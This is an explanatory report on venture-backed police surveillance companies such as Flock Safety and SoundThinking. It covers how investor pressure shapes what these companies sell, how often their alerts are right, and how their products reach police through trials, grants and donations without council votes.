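# Venture-Backed Police Surveillance Companies and Who Holds Them to Account

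## The products, the companies and what accountability means here

Police forces in the United States rent or buy much of their surveillance equipment from private companies. Several of the best known grew on venture capital, which is money that investment funds put into young private companies in exchange for part ownership. The funds profit only if the company is later sold at a much higher price or lists on a stock exchange. The largest of these companies is Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, which sells cameras that read licence plates. It has sold them since 2017, at first to homeowners' associations and neighbourhood watch groups, according to *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs* (Wilkins, 2026). *Flock Safety has been a venture darling* (Gioino, 2026) reported that by August 2026 Flock operated in more than 5,000 communities across 49 states.

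*Police Tech* (2023), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues that these companies' tools help solve crimes and save lives, and that good rules can deal with the legitimate worries. Shahid's *Dragnet Surveillance by Design* (2026) argues that the same tools amount to automated tracking of people whom nobody suspects of anything, by firms whose profit motive has become hard to separate from the state's work.

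### The products

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sorts police surveillance technology into sixteen kinds on the site that includes its *Gunshot Detection*. Ankle monitors, phone-tracking devices and body cameras are among them but mostly fall outside this subject. Six products are relevant here.

- **Plate readers** photograph every passing car, read the plate automatically and store it with the time, the place and often details of the vehicle, such as dents or bumper stickers. Software compares each plate with a hot list, a list of wanted plates, and a match sends police an alert. Police can also search the stored scans later.
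- **Gunshot detection** uses microphones on poles and rooftops, 15 to 20 of them per square mile in the best-known system. When at least three pick up a possible shot, the audio goes to human reviewers, who alert the police.
- **Crime prediction** software takes records of past crimes, sometimes with other data, and suggests where crime is likely next. Some versions have tried to predict who will commit it.
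- **Facial recognition** compares one photograph with a large collection and returns the most similar faces. An officer still has to decide whether any of them is the right person.
- **Drones** carry cameras, often thermal ones. Vendors now sell them as "first responders" that fly to an emergency call ahead of the officers.
- **Joining software** puts all of this on one screen. Palantir's Gotham, in Shahid's account, combines plate scans with social media, arrest records and files from commercial data brokers.

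The last of these can make errors in the others more serious. FlockOS, Flock's version, can send a drone after a car that a plate reader has flagged, so a mistaken flag can lead to a drone flight before a person checks it.

### How often an alert is right

Precision, the share of a system's alerts that turn out to be right, is the measure that matters to a driver whom police pull over. Sellers often quote other figures. ITIF, for instance, repeats ShotSpotter's claim that its gunshot detection system, the leading one, is 97 percent accurate. A figure like that means little until the company explains what it counted.

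Here is an invented example with round numbers. A city's plate readers scan 1,000,000 cars, of which 100 really are on the hot list. The readers catch all 100. They also produce a false match once in every 10,000 scans, by reading an ordinary plate as a wanted one. The 999,900 ordinary cars therefore yield about 100 false matches, and police receive about 200 alerts:

precision = right alerts ÷ all alerts = 100 ÷ (100 + 100) = 50 percent

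Suppose plate readers scan a million cars, 100 of them wanted, and handle 99.99 percent of the scans correctly. They would give about 100 right alerts and 100 wrong ones, a precision (the share of alerts that are right) of about 50 percent. Precision is this low because wanted cars are rare, and a tiny error rate applied to a huge number of innocent cars produces as many alerts as the wanted cars do. If only 10 of the million cars were wanted, the same cameras would give 10 right alerts and 100 wrong ones, a precision of about 9 percent. A vendor therefore can't promise a precision figure without knowing how many wanted cars drive past, and a police force can't infer one from a test of how well the cameras read plates.

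Flock scans twenty billion vehicles a month, according to Shahid. At that volume, even one false match per million scans would mean 20,000 wrong alerts a month.

An officer can catch a wrong alert by comparing the photograph with the plate and the car before making a stop. In April 2024 a Flock camera in Toledo, Ohio, misread the plate of Brandon Upchurch's pickup truck and flagged it as stolen. Officers stopped him, set a police dog on him and arrested him. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. This would not have happened if the camera had read the plate correctly or the officers had caught the error, so it is hard to decide who should answer for it.

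### The companies and their money

Flock is still private, and its founders and investors, including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, each own part of it (O'Neill, 2026, *Who Owns The Company Behind Flock's Controversial Traffic Cameras?*). It raised $500 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $8.3 billion, and in the first half of the year it reported more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its running subscriptions, according to a commentary by Overcash (2026), *From an $8.3 billion valuation to mass layoffs*. Nearly 300 state and local governments have cancelled or declined to renew agreements with Flock since January, according to the civil rights group Secure Justice. In October, Flock laid off about 270 of its roughly 1,600 employees. On 2 December, it announced that it would cut its staff by another 28 percent and concentrate on drones, "responsible"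 plate reading and community safety (Flock Safety, 2026, *An Important Update on Our Team*). The December cut affected 391 people (WSB-TV, 2026, *Flock lays off 391 employees*).

Flock Safety remains a very large business, with more than 100,000 cameras in the US according to *Flock surveillance cameras are spreading across the US* (Popa, 2026). It now also offers gunshot detection, video, drones and software, and will sell a city all of its products under a single subscription. Its website has pages for churches, hospitals, shops and apartment blocks as well as police.

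Four other venture-backed companies come up often. Skydio, a Californian drone maker, is backed by Andreessen Horowitz, as is Flock. BRINC makes drones for police and emergency services. Index Ventures is a leading backer, and Motorola Solutions, a much older police supplier, has also invested. Clearview AI sells face searches against billions of photographs copied from the internet, and the investor Peter Thiel was an early backer. Peregrine, whose software joins up a police force's separate databases, has raised money from Sequoia Capital. All four were still private companies in 2025.

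Other companies have already been through the venture stage. Palantir took early money from Thiel's fund and In-Q-Tel, the investment arm the CIA set up, and its shares have traded publicly since 2020. ShotSpotter went public in 2017 and renamed itself SoundThinking in 2023. PredPol, the best-known crime prediction start-up, changed its name to Geolitica. Mergr's *SoundThinking Acquires Geolitica*, an entry in a database of company deals, dates the sale to 27 September 2023. SoundThinking still sells a product for directing patrols, ResourceRouter, alongside its gunshot sensors, a police search engine and a plate reader.

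SoundThinking may leave the stock market through a proposed buyout by Transom Capital Group, a private equity firm. In late September 2026, the law firm Ademi LLP questioned the price in a notice to shareholders, *SSTI Shareholder Alert* (2026).

The established competitors are Axon, which makes the Taser and most of the body cameras that American police wear, and Motorola Solutions, which makes their radios. Both are publicly traded and buy smaller technology firms. In January 2025, for example, Motorola Solutions announced the purchase of a company that makes voice software for frontline workers (Motorola Solutions, 2025). A venture fund gets paid when a startup it has invested in is bought by a company like these or goes public.

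Outsiders can usually learn more about a listed company's finances than a private company's. Securities law requires listed companies to publish their accounts, so anyone can look up that SoundThinking lost $9.4 million in 2025 on revenue of $104.1 million. Flock, which is private, has about five times that revenue, but the public learns only what Flock or its investors choose to disclose and what employees tell reporters. If the Transom purchase goes through, SoundThinking will probably stop publishing its accounts too. Neither kind of company has to tell its shareholders how many drivers its cameras have misidentified, unless the number becomes large enough to threaten the business.

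### What accountability means

"Accountability" is used for almost anything good in government, so a narrow definition helps. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) is about the European Union, but its definition carries over well. It defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

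Accountability requires only that consequences be possible, since a forum that could punish someone and decides not to has still held them to account. Consequences can include a veto or something informal, such as a ruined reputation, and they can come from somebody other than the forum. With police technology, for example, a city auditor may only be able to write a critical report, but the council that reads it can cut a budget.

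Transparency alone does not make a company accountable, because it can publish a blog post or a page of statistics without any particular body being entitled to question it and without necessarily facing consequences. Bovens also separates accountability, which looks back at conduct, from consultation, which happens before a decision. On that view, a council's first vote on new cameras is a form of control over the police but not yet accountability, because there is no conduct to judge. The vote on renewing the contract a few years later can be both control and accountability.

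Cancelled contracts are a harder case. If a council publicly questions its police chief and the vendor about how officers used the cameras, then ends the contract, all three parts of accountability are present. If a contract lapses because a grant ran out, the vendor loses the same money, but nobody has judged how the cameras were used. Secure Justice counts nearly 300 governments that left Flock, but the count alone does not show how many belong in each group. Overcash, who thinks the political risk is real, concedes that nobody knows how much of Flock's slowdown comes from opposition and how much from competition.

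### Who can question whom

A company, a police force, a council and the courts stand between the fund that invests and the person whose car passes the camera. The table shows the usual American arrangement, though details vary by place. A county sheriff, for example, normally answers directly to voters.

| Who answers | To whom | How the questioning happens | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its investors | Board meetings and, if listed, public accounts | New management, no further money |
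| Company | Police force or city | The contract | Non-renewal, termination, a claim for breach |
| Police force | City council or county board | Hearings, votes on budgets and contracts | Refusal, new rules, cancellation |
| Officer, city, sometimes the company | Court | A lawsuit, or a challenge to evidence in a criminal trial | Damages, court orders, excluded evidence |
| Council members | Residents | Elections, public meetings, records requests | Loss of office |

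Residents have no contract with the company and no seat on its board, and most never learn that its system flagged them. They can hold it to account only through a lawsuit or the council. They have even less influence over the investors, who answer to the people whose money they manage, and those people have asked for a return.

In September 2025, Sacramento city staff asked the city council to suspend competitive bidding and approve up to $2,654,445 for SoundThinking to keep monitoring three gunshot detection systems until June 2030 (City of Sacramento, *Agreement*, 2025). The request needed a two-thirds vote and listed a police captain as the contact for questions. So the captain answers to the council, and the company's obligations to the city depend on the terms of the contract.

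Surveillance equipment can also come into use without the city council's approval. Ben Horowitz, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, and his wife gave the Las Vegas police $6.3 million of Flock and Skydio equipment through a police foundation, a private charity that raises money for a force. Shahid points out that the gift bypassed the council. A homeowners' association that rents the same cameras doesn't need the council's approval either.

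Upchurch's case did reach court. A federal judge approved a $35,000 settlement between him and the arresting officer and reportedly remarked that "Flock Flocked up". By then Upchurch had lost his job, sold the truck and been evicted. One settlement can't show whether a court would have made Flock pay, but it does show that a vendor can be blamed while someone else pays.

### Two questions

People often make two complaints about these companies together, but the complaints need different evidence. The first is that the companies escape answering for harm because, when a product errs or someone misuses it, the police blame the software, the vendor points to its contract, and neither gives the injured person an explanation. Testing this requires evidence from contracts, lawsuits and error rates. The second is that the public loses control of policing because the police get equipment without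 a vote, a network lets officers elsewhere search a town's data, or leaving a supplier costs too much. This could happen even if vendors paid promptly for every mistake.

In May 2025, Denver's council rejected a $666,000 extension of the city's Flock contract over privacy concerns. Less than a year later, Overcash notes, the city gave Axon a one-year, $150,000 contract for plate readers. Flock had faced a consequence, but what Denver's residents gained depends on who may search the new cameras' data, for what reasons, and how long Axon keeps it.

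## How venture funding shapes what the companies build and sell

Flock cut jobs in December 2026 because its revenue had not grown fast enough, although subscriptions brought in over $500 million a year. Most owners would be pleased with a business of that size, but venture investors need more from it because of how their funds make money.

### How a venture fund makes money

A firm such as Andreessen Horowitz invests mostly other people's money. Pension funds, insurers, foundations and rich individuals put cash into a fund, and the firm's partners choose the start-ups. According to Schwarz's *From blitzkrieg to blitzscaling*, a critical study of venture money in military technology, the partners usually take an annual fee of 2 to 3 percent of the portfolio's value, plus 20 to 30 percent of the gains at the end, and have 10 to 12 years to turn the fund's shares into cash through a sale or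 a listing.

Most of the start-ups will disappoint their investors. Schwarz cites a rule of thumb that 6 percent of deals produce 60 percent of the returns, and says the usual target is three to five times the money invested.

A hypothetical fund puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, and its partners hope to turn the $100 million into $300 million. Thirteen start-ups fail and return nothing. Six each return the $5 million they received, or $30 million in all. To reach the target, the last one has to return $270 million, 54 times what the fund put in. A start-up that grew steadily and doubled in value would return $10 million, which hardly matters to the total. Nobody can tell in advance which start-up will be the big one, so the partners want all 20 to aim for a return that large.

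Start-ups raise money in rounds, every 12 to 18 months in Schwarz's account, and investors expect the company's valuation to have risen each time. The investor Reid Hoffman calls the extreme version of this push for growth "blitzscaling", in which a company puts speed ahead of efficiency and accepts that it will make mistakes. Schwarz objects that in military work other people suffer the consequences of those mistakes, and the same objection applies to policing. Toledo police arrested Brandon Upchurch after a camera misread his license plate, and he had no say in how much error was acceptable.

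Investors also have some direct control, because the lead investor in a funding round commonly gets a seat on the board, which approves the budget and can replace the chief executive. Investors usually hold preferred shares, which pay out in a sale before the ordinary shares held by founders and employees. Under the most common terms, investors can either take back what they paid or convert to ordinary shares, whichever is worth more. Flock has raised about $1.2 billion. If all of that bought shares on those terms and Flock then sold for $1.2 billion, founders and employees would get nothing for their ordinary shares. The people who run such a company therefore have their own reasons to hold out for a very large sale.

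### What investors paid for Flock

Andreessen Horowitz led a funding round for Flock in 2021, when two of its partners called the company "effectively the only game in town" (Gioino, 2026, *Meet Flock, the $8 billion startup backed by a16z and Tiger*). Tiger Global led the next round, in February 2022. Investors valued Flock at $4.8 billion in 2024 and at $7.5 billion in March 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz led again, Hu reported for Reuters. Greenoaks, Founders Fund and Kleiner Perkins also invested in 2025. David George, an Andreessen Horowitz partner, told Hu that Flock's market share among police departments could create "a venture-scale outcome", meaning a sale or listing large enough to make an entire fund profitable. Flock had already hired a finance chief as it prepared for a listing but had not set a date.

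| Round | Money raised | Valuation | Annual recurring revenue | Valuation ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | $150 million | $3.5 billion | $48–96 million (estimate) | 36–73 |
| March 2025 | $275 million | $7.5 billion | over $300 million | about 25 |
| April 2026 | $500 million | $8.3 billion | over $500 million | about 17 |

Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, estimated the 2022 revenue. The 2026 row uses Flock's own figures, which don't quite fit with the others. Sacra describes a smaller deal, with roughly $200 million of new shares sold at about 6 percent above the previous round's price. Hu put total funding at over $950 million after the 2025 round, so Flock's present total of $1.2 billion also implies new funding closer to $200 million than $500 million. Both accounts could be right if earlier shareholders sold some of the shares.

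According to Sacra's figure, Flock's revenue grew by about two thirds between the last two rounds while its share price barely moved, so investors were paying much less for each dollar of revenue than they had a year earlier. They also knew about Flock's troubles by then. While the company was talking to them, Axios (2026) reported that it was facing criticism in dozens of cities and that some had suspended or ended contracts.

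Suppose an investor who bought in April 2026 wants three times the money back, the bottom of Schwarz's range. Suppose also that buyers will pay ten times annual revenue when the investor sells, since they tend to pay less per dollar of revenue as a company's growth slows.

- Valuation needed: $8.3 billion × 3 = $24.9 billion
- Revenue needed: $24.9 billion ÷ 10 = about $2.5 billion a year
- Revenue per police agency: $2.5 billion ÷ 18,000 = about $138,000 a year

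Flock's revenue would have to grow fivefold. The last line assumes that all of the roughly 18,000 police agencies in the United States, many of which have only a handful of officers, sign up and that nobody else buys anything. A more realistic version keeps Flock's 5,000 or so agencies and assumes that 30 percent of revenue comes from business customers, the share Hu reported in 2025. Each agency would then have to pay about $350,000 a year. The same calculation with today's revenue gives $70,000.

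This estimate depends heavily on the multiple of ten, which is a guess. If buyers still paid 17 times revenue, $1.5 billion in revenue would be enough. If Flock issued more shares in the meantime, it would need more revenue.

The speed of growth also matters to investors. At 70 percent a year, the rate Flock reported in March 2025, revenue grows fivefold in about three years. At 30 percent it takes six years, and at 20 percent nearly nine, which is most of a fund's life.

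### Where more revenue can come from

The obvious way for Flock to grow is to sign up more police forces, but it may already have the ones that are easy to win. It had over 4,800 law enforcement customers in March 2025 and over 5,000 in April 2026. Both counts are rounded, so the real increase could be larger. Even so, new police customers alone are unlikely to explain a two-thirds rise in revenue. Much of the new revenue probably came from private buyers or from selling more to existing police customers.

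Flock had private buyers from the start. Gioino found that homeowners' associations made up more than 40 percent of the business four years in, before police contracts overtook them. Sacra's *Anduril for your HOA* puts the price at about $2,500 a year per camera, including hardware, maintenance and updates. By March 2025 Flock also had nearly 1,000 business customers, among them big retailers and healthcare systems. Thirty percent of $300 million, divided among 1,000 businesses, is about $90,000 each. The 4,800 police agencies can't have averaged more than about $44,000, so a retail chain with car parks in many towns can evidently be worth more to Flock than a town.

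Over half of Flock's new revenue now comes from products other than plate readers, the company confirmed to Gioino. When Flock announced its March 2025 funding round in *Accelerating Innovation* (2025), it already sold gunshot detection and video cameras and had bought Aerodome, a drone business. It said it would spend some of the new money on drones built in the United States and on Nova, software that lets investigators analyse several sources of data together. Existing customers are the cheapest to sell these products to, because the contract and the officers' logins are already in place. A council that approved plate readers may be discussing gunshot detectors and drones a few years later.

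New software can also change what installed cameras can do. Officers can now search stored images from thousands of jurisdictions by typing a description, such as a car's colour or a bumper sticker, without needing a plate number. A city whose subscription includes updates can end up with a more powerful system than the one its council discussed.

Each police force that shares its scans makes the system more useful to all the others, because they can search those scans too. A rival with better cameras would find a large network hard to match, which helps explain why George cares about market share. The national database is a main attraction for police and also Flock's most controversial feature, according to Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*. A cautious city that keeps its scans to itself makes the product slightly worse for every other customer, so its interests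 conflict with the company's.

Langley replies that communities, not Flock, decide how widely to share data and how long to keep it. In August 2026, Flock also suggested that customers keep scans for 7 days by default, down from 30. The change may have little effect on police, since Langley says over 90 percent of searches without a full plate happen within a week, but a company that only wanted a bigger database would not have suggested it.

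### When growth slowed

That same month, Langley told Gioino that Flock was adding customers at ten times the rate it was losing them. This can be true of a company falling well short of its plans. If Flock gained 1,000 customers and lost 100 in one year, then gained 500 and lost 50 in the next, the ratio would stay at ten while growth halved. A homeowners' association with two cameras also counts the same as a large city in this ratio.

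Flock made its October cut through voluntary buyouts, according to Primack's *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (2026). The December layoffs followed slower growth than Flock had expected and left the company with just over 1,000 people, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026).

Langley and his co-founder Paige Todd told staff that some of the year's difficulties were common to the industry and others specific to Flock. They did not name officers' misuse of the cameras as a reason for the cuts. In the public version of their message, which Cox quotes, they promised staff a discussion of "how we intend to accelerate growth in 2027".

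Drones are a large part of Flock's plan. The company called them its fastest-growing product line. ABC News reported that Flock would run Aerodome as an independent brand with its own engineers, but Primack reported that it was folding the drone team into its wider product team. Either way, Flock chose to concentrate on drones after a year of protest about fixed cameras. It also promised to release a new product within weeks to prevent abuse of its plate readers, but did not explain how the safeguards would work.

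Both decisions make sense for a company that needs growth, because it has to sell something new and, if misuse is driving customers away, make misuse harder. But commercial pressure to curb misuse works only where customers find out about it and are able to leave. A resident whom an officer has tracked without cause is not a customer, so Flock loses no business from that resident's distrust until a council or a police chief acts on it.

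### How other police start-ups raised money

Investors have kept funding the field while Flock has struggled. The table compares Flock's figures with those of three other start-ups, and the last column divides each valuation by the number of agencies.

| Company | Latest deal | Valuation | Agencies served | Valuation per agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flock | $500 million, April 2026 | $8.3 billion | over 5,000 | about $1.7 million |
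| Peregrine | $250 million, June 2026 | $6.8 billion | over 400 | about $17 million |
| Skydio | $1.2 billion, November 2026 | $5.2 billion before the new money | over 1,200 | about $4.3 million |
| BRINC | $125 million, July 2026 | a little under $1 billion | over 900 | about $1 million |

Valuation is a crude measure of how much these companies need to sell to police, because Skydio also sells to armies and Flock to shops. Even so, Peregrine stands out because its valuation rose from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion in 15 months (Lazarus, 2026, *The AI company powering public safety operations for the 2026 World Cup*). Its chief executive, Nick Noone, would not disclose revenue but expected to be working with close to 1,000 cities by the end of the year, more than double its number of customers in June.

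Unlike Flock, Peregrine puts up no cameras. It combines records that a government already holds, such as police files, emergency call logs and building permits. Noone says Peregrine doesn't use facial recognition and actively flags misuse of data. Venture money therefore doesn't always lead to more sensors on the street, but it does push Peregrine to combine more of each city's records and to do so in many more cities. Residents have turned up at council meetings to oppose the company's contracts.

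Skydio is a weaker example of growth at any cost. When it raised $110 million in April 2026, its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the most significant fact was "how little we are raising", because the company's need for capital was falling fast (Skydio, 2026). DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that the number of public safety agencies using Skydio's drones had still doubled in a year.

Seven months later, Axon agreed to invest about $1.2 billion in Skydio after the two companies decided against a full takeover (Page, 2026, *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition*). According to Sacra, part of the money goes to existing shareholders, so early investors can cash in without waiting for a sale or a stock market listing. Axon also becomes the only distributor of Skydio drones to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada, according to SecurityInfoWatch's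 *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Police departments there that want Skydio drones will have to get them through Axon, which may already supply their Tasers and body cameras.

BRINC has taken a similar path with Motorola Solutions, which invested in April 2025 and led the $125 million round in July 2026. BRINC (2026) said it aims to put emergency response drones at the country's 80,000 police and fire stations. GeekWire reported that its valuation had nearly doubled in a year, from $480 million. Axon and Motorola can profit from a start-up's drones by selling them to their existing customers, even if the start-up never goes public. That may reduce the pressure for a quick, large exit, but it also leaves police forces with fewer independent suppliers.

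### The companies' case

The strongest argument for venture funding of police technology is that it helps small towns. A town with ten officers can't design a plate reader or write the software to search it, but at the price Sacra gives, it can rent ten Flock cameras for about $25,000 a year, including repairs. Sacra estimates that Flock's systems cost roughly a tenth as much as older suppliers' equipment. More broadly, Noone argues that Silicon Valley "has largely failed the American government" and that states and cities have suffered most. On this view, somebody had to spend heavily before the first town paid anything, and no town council would have done so.

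Investors also carry the financial risk. If BRINC never reaches its 80,000 stations, the investors who put in more than $280 million will lose money, and a city with a yearly subscription will lose a supplier. Taxpayers won't have to rescue a failed development project, as they might if a government had funded it.

Schwarz quotes an account of venture-backed companies that deliberately lose money by undercutting their rivals' prices to capture a market, then raise more cash to do it again. Flock publishes its recurring revenue but not its profits, so outsiders can't tell whether its low prices cover its costs. If they don't, investors are paying part of each town's bill for now, and Flock's valuation suggests they will want that money back through higher prices or sales of more products. By then, the town's records and its officers' routines may depend on Flock, making it costly to switch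 suppliers, a problem known as lock-in.

The risks are also unequal, which the companies leave out of their argument. A fund spreads its money over many start-ups and expects most of them to disappoint, while a town usually has one supplier of plate readers. Towns that rent from Flock now depend on a company with over a third fewer staff than it had in September, and they had no say in how fast it should grow.

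## How the products reach police without a public vote

A town can decide whether to rent from Flock, though not how fast the company grows. The ordinary purchasing process gives several people a chance to object before the town signs a contract. Police forces can bypass some of them, and the usual ways of doing so are legal.

### The normal purchase

The police tell the city what they need and roughly what it will cost. City staff publish a request for proposals, which invites any company to bid, then compare the bids and recommend one. The council debates the contract in public and votes on it before the city signs. San Francisco's police invited bids for body cameras, a records system and software for a real-time crime centre. This is a control room where staff watch feeds from cameras, drones and plate readers together. The contract would run five years with an option for five more, according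 to GovTech's *SFPD Seeks Vendor Proposals for Public Safety Technology Ecosystem*.

Even a city that takes every step has to judge whether the product works, and for that it relies heavily on the vendor. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured how much vendors disclose on a form of 23 open questions. The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, asks AI vendors to fill in this form. Two researchers scored the 39 forms that vendors had completed by October 2025, giving each topic 1 to 3 points. The team also interviewed 9 people from vendors and 10 from government.

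Vendors were good at explaining what their products are for, and 16 of the 39 forms earned full marks for it. But 22 forms got the lowest mark for describing the training data. Twenty-one reported no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. One vendor that did give a number wrote "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". No vendor reported a test on publicly available data, so a buyer couldn't repeat any of the tests.

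The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable register, so vendors treat them as advertising and worry that a frank answer will help a competitor or a lawyer. The coalition mostly checks that forms are complete, not that they are accurate. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that the forms are a useful start to a conversation, which buyers should follow with real testing. Their evidence bears only indirectly on policing, because the forms covered many kinds of government software, such as building-permit tools, and none of the officials interviewed worked for a police force. Still, a council choosing plate readers has the same problem when a seller quotes an accuracy figure without explaining it.

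### Ways to skip a step

In a free trial, a vendor lends a police force its equipment for a few weeks or months. There is no spending to approve, so there may be no vote. By the time the first bill arrives, officers are using the product and can point to arrests, so a council that refuses to pay has to take the product away from them.

Many cities also let a police chief or city manager sign small contracts alone. If the limit were $50,000 a year, a chief could rent 19 cameras for $47,500 without asking the council, based on Sacra's estimate that Flock charges about $2,500 per camera. A network large enough to follow a car across a small town could therefore cost too little to require a vote. Counting everything a city pays one supplier over several years toward the limit would make a vote harder to avoid.

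Cities can usually skip competitive bidding when only one company can supply what they need. Plate readers fit this exception well, because a police force that requires access to Flock's national network can buy only from Flock. When Sacramento staff proposed keeping SoundThinking without competitive bidding, the council still had to vote, but it had no rival offer to compare.

Under a joint purchasing agreement, one government or buying group runs the competitive bidding and other towns buy on the same terms. A town with ten officers and no purchasing department saves months of work, and vendors have still competed for the contract. However, the town's residents had no chance to influence the requirements, for example by asking for a short data retention period.

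Police can also use equipment that somebody else has bought. Home Depot and Lowe's are among Flock's main retail partners, according to 48 Hills' *Fighting back against the growing surveillance state* (2026), and a shop that shares its scans gives police more coverage without any public purchase. One institutional investor asked Home Depot about the privacy risks of sharing that data with police, a question that a city council might never have the chance to ask. San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, which serves as the city council, did hold a vote in 2022, deciding 7 to 4 to give police wider use of cameras that private owners had already put up, as 48 Hills reported in *Supes approve police spy cameras after debate that reflects national political instability* (2022).

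### Grants and Crump's argument

State and federal grants are the best studied of these routes. In *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement*, the law professor Catherine Crump (2016) argues that when a city buys surveillance equipment, it also decides how much surveillance it will have, even if nobody treats the purchase that way. The federal government can't order local police to watch people more closely, but it can pay for the equipment. Two Homeland Security programmes alone awarded $18.3 billion between 2003 and 2014, though not all of it went on surveillance. The grants are meant to prevent terrorism, but the police then use the equipment in ordinary cases.

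Her examples come from three cities. Oakland's council spent two minutes reviewing a plan to join the city's surveillance systems in one centre. In San Diego, elected officials were only dimly aware that the agency they supervised had built a facial recognition system. In Seattle, council members were surprised to find drones on a committee table. When they asked where the drones had come from, they were told that they had approved the purchase two years earlier.

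Seattle is the clearest case against relying on a public vote alone, because its council voted without understanding what it was voting for. Crump therefore proposes that the federal government require elected officials to take part in these decisions, give them meaningful information and insist on a written policy for each technology. A council that gets free equipment and no explanation has little reason to ask difficult questions, and when something goes wrong, residents can't easily tell whether to blame the council, the police or the federal government.

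A grant can also remove the check of competitive bidding. The San Francisco Board of Supervisors (2025) waived the city's bidding rules for equipment that police bought with a federal grant for a project to intercept vehicles. The grant still had public oversight because the board made this decision, but the city did not have to consider rival companies.

Crump wrote about federal money, and Joh (2017) extended the argument to the private companies that sell the equipment. Gifts raise a further problem, because the donor may also own part of the company that gets paid.

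### Ben Horowitz and the Las Vegas police

Such gifts usually go through police foundations. In Los Angeles, the retailer Target gave the police foundation $178,000 to pay for Palantir's services, according to EFF. Foundations generally say that, as private charities, they don't have to answer public records requests, although a judge ordered Atlanta's foundation to release some documents.

The Las Vegas case is much larger. Ben Horowitz, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz is a major investor in Flock, lives in the city with his wife, Felicia. He described their gifts in an October 2024 post, which he wrote because he had heard that the news site TechCrunch was preparing an article about them. The table combines the amounts in *Safety First* (Horowitz, 2024) with those in two later news reports, *Thanks to a donation from a Silicon Valley billionaire* (Hill, 2025) and The Nevada Independent's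 *Vegas police are big users of license plate readers*.

| Gift | Amount | Had Horowitz's firm invested in the maker? |
|---|---|---|
| Skydio drones and Flock plate readers, by October 2024 | about $6.3 million | Yes, both |
| Emergency call software from Prepared911, by October 2024 | $400,000 | Yes |
| Computer terminals, by October 2024 | $800,000 | Not stated |
| Gym, coffee machine and ice machine for emergency call staff, by October 2024 | about $120,000 | Not stated |
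| Ten Tesla Cybertrucks, 2025 | about $2.7 million | Not stated |
| More Flock plate readers, October 2025 | almost $1.9 million | Yes |
| Flock software, October 2025 | $2.47 million | Yes |

About 88 percent of the $7.6 million that Horowitz listed in 2024 paid for products from companies his firm had invested in. Hill also reported that the couple had given $8 million to $9 million for the force's drone programme, a total that may include some of the gifts in the table.

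The Nevada Independent gave two reasons the gifts didn't go through public meetings. The police weren't asking for public money, so they didn't have to hold a hearing. The money for the cameras also went to the police foundation, a charity, and Nevada's open meeting law doesn't cover its discussions. The gifts weren't secret, because minutes of the police force's fiscal affairs committee recorded the October 2025 gifts. But the Clark County Commission, the area's elected body, didn't discuss the cameras at any of its 2025 meetings. Donors also don't always need a foundation, since police told the Las Vegas Review-Journal that the gift of Cybertrucks had not gone through theirs (*Metro's 'mystery' Cybertruck donor revealed*, 2025).

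The force now runs about 200 Flock cameras. It did not publish its plate reader policy online, so The Nevada Independent had to request a copy. Its 2023 contract gives Flock broad rights to use the data. The Las Vegas city government, which is separate from the force, has 22 Flock cameras and a public page that shows how often officers search them. That makes it hard to argue that publishing such information would ruin investigations.

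The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Blurring the lines* (2025) describes emails in which police leaders kept Horowitz informed about how they were using his gifts, including where they would install the plate readers. In one email, he asked why the police needed a certain number of drone stations per neighbourhood. A donor might reasonably ask that to avoid wasting money, but residents had no hearing where they could ask it. Neither Horowitz nor the police answered the newspaper's questions about whether he or his firm could see the data.

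The sheriff, Kevin McMahill, also appeared with Flock's founder, Garrett Langley, at Andreessen Horowitz's LP Summit ("LP" stands for limited partner, an outside investor in a fund). The firm published their talk as *Drones, Data, and Deterrence* (Ulevitch, Langley and McMahill, 2024). McMahill's presence let the firm show its investors a satisfied police customer.

### Why Horowitz and the police wanted the gifts

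Horowitz's reasons are partly personal, as his wife grew up in a high-crime area and saw many friends murdered. He argues that better intelligence reduces armed confrontations and car chases, which protects suspects as well as officers. He also believes governments struggle to budget for new technology, and that a gift gives the police "a running start". He chose Las Vegas because, by his account, its police solved 92 percent of murders, the highest rate in the country.

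McMahill's reason is money, since almost all of his $1.5 billion budget goes on salaries and benefits. He says that 75 to 80 percent of the city's crime happens in ten areas, which he wants to surround with a "technology bubble". As an elected sheriff he answers to voters, but they can judge the arrangement only if they know about it.

Horowitz reported that homicides fell from 101 to 80 between 2023 and 2024, and shootings from 668 to 525. These figures are weak evidence for the cameras. He published them in October 2024, so the 2024 figures can't cover the whole year, and he didn't say whether the 2023 figures covered the same months. Homicides also fell across the United States in 2024, including in cities that received no such gifts.

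His figures for Flock alone are more useful. Stolen vehicle alerts rose by 48 percent, from 2,841 to 4,194, but arrests rose by only 17 percent, from 544 to 639. Arrests per 100 alerts fell from 19 to 15, which shows that the number of alerts is a poor measure of what the gift achieved. The fall doesn't show that more alerts were wrong, because police can recover a stolen car without arresting anyone.

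Rough arithmetic suggests that Horowitz would gain little directly from gifts that bring revenue to companies his funds invest in. At the March 2025 price of about 25 times revenue, a gift that paid for a $1 million yearly subscription would support $25 million of Flock's valuation. If Horowitz's funds owned a tenth of Flock, a figure assumed here for illustration, their stake would be worth $2.5 million more on paper. The firm's partners would typically share 20 to 30 percent of that gain, or $500,000 to $750,000, so Horowitz would receive less than the $1 million he gave away.

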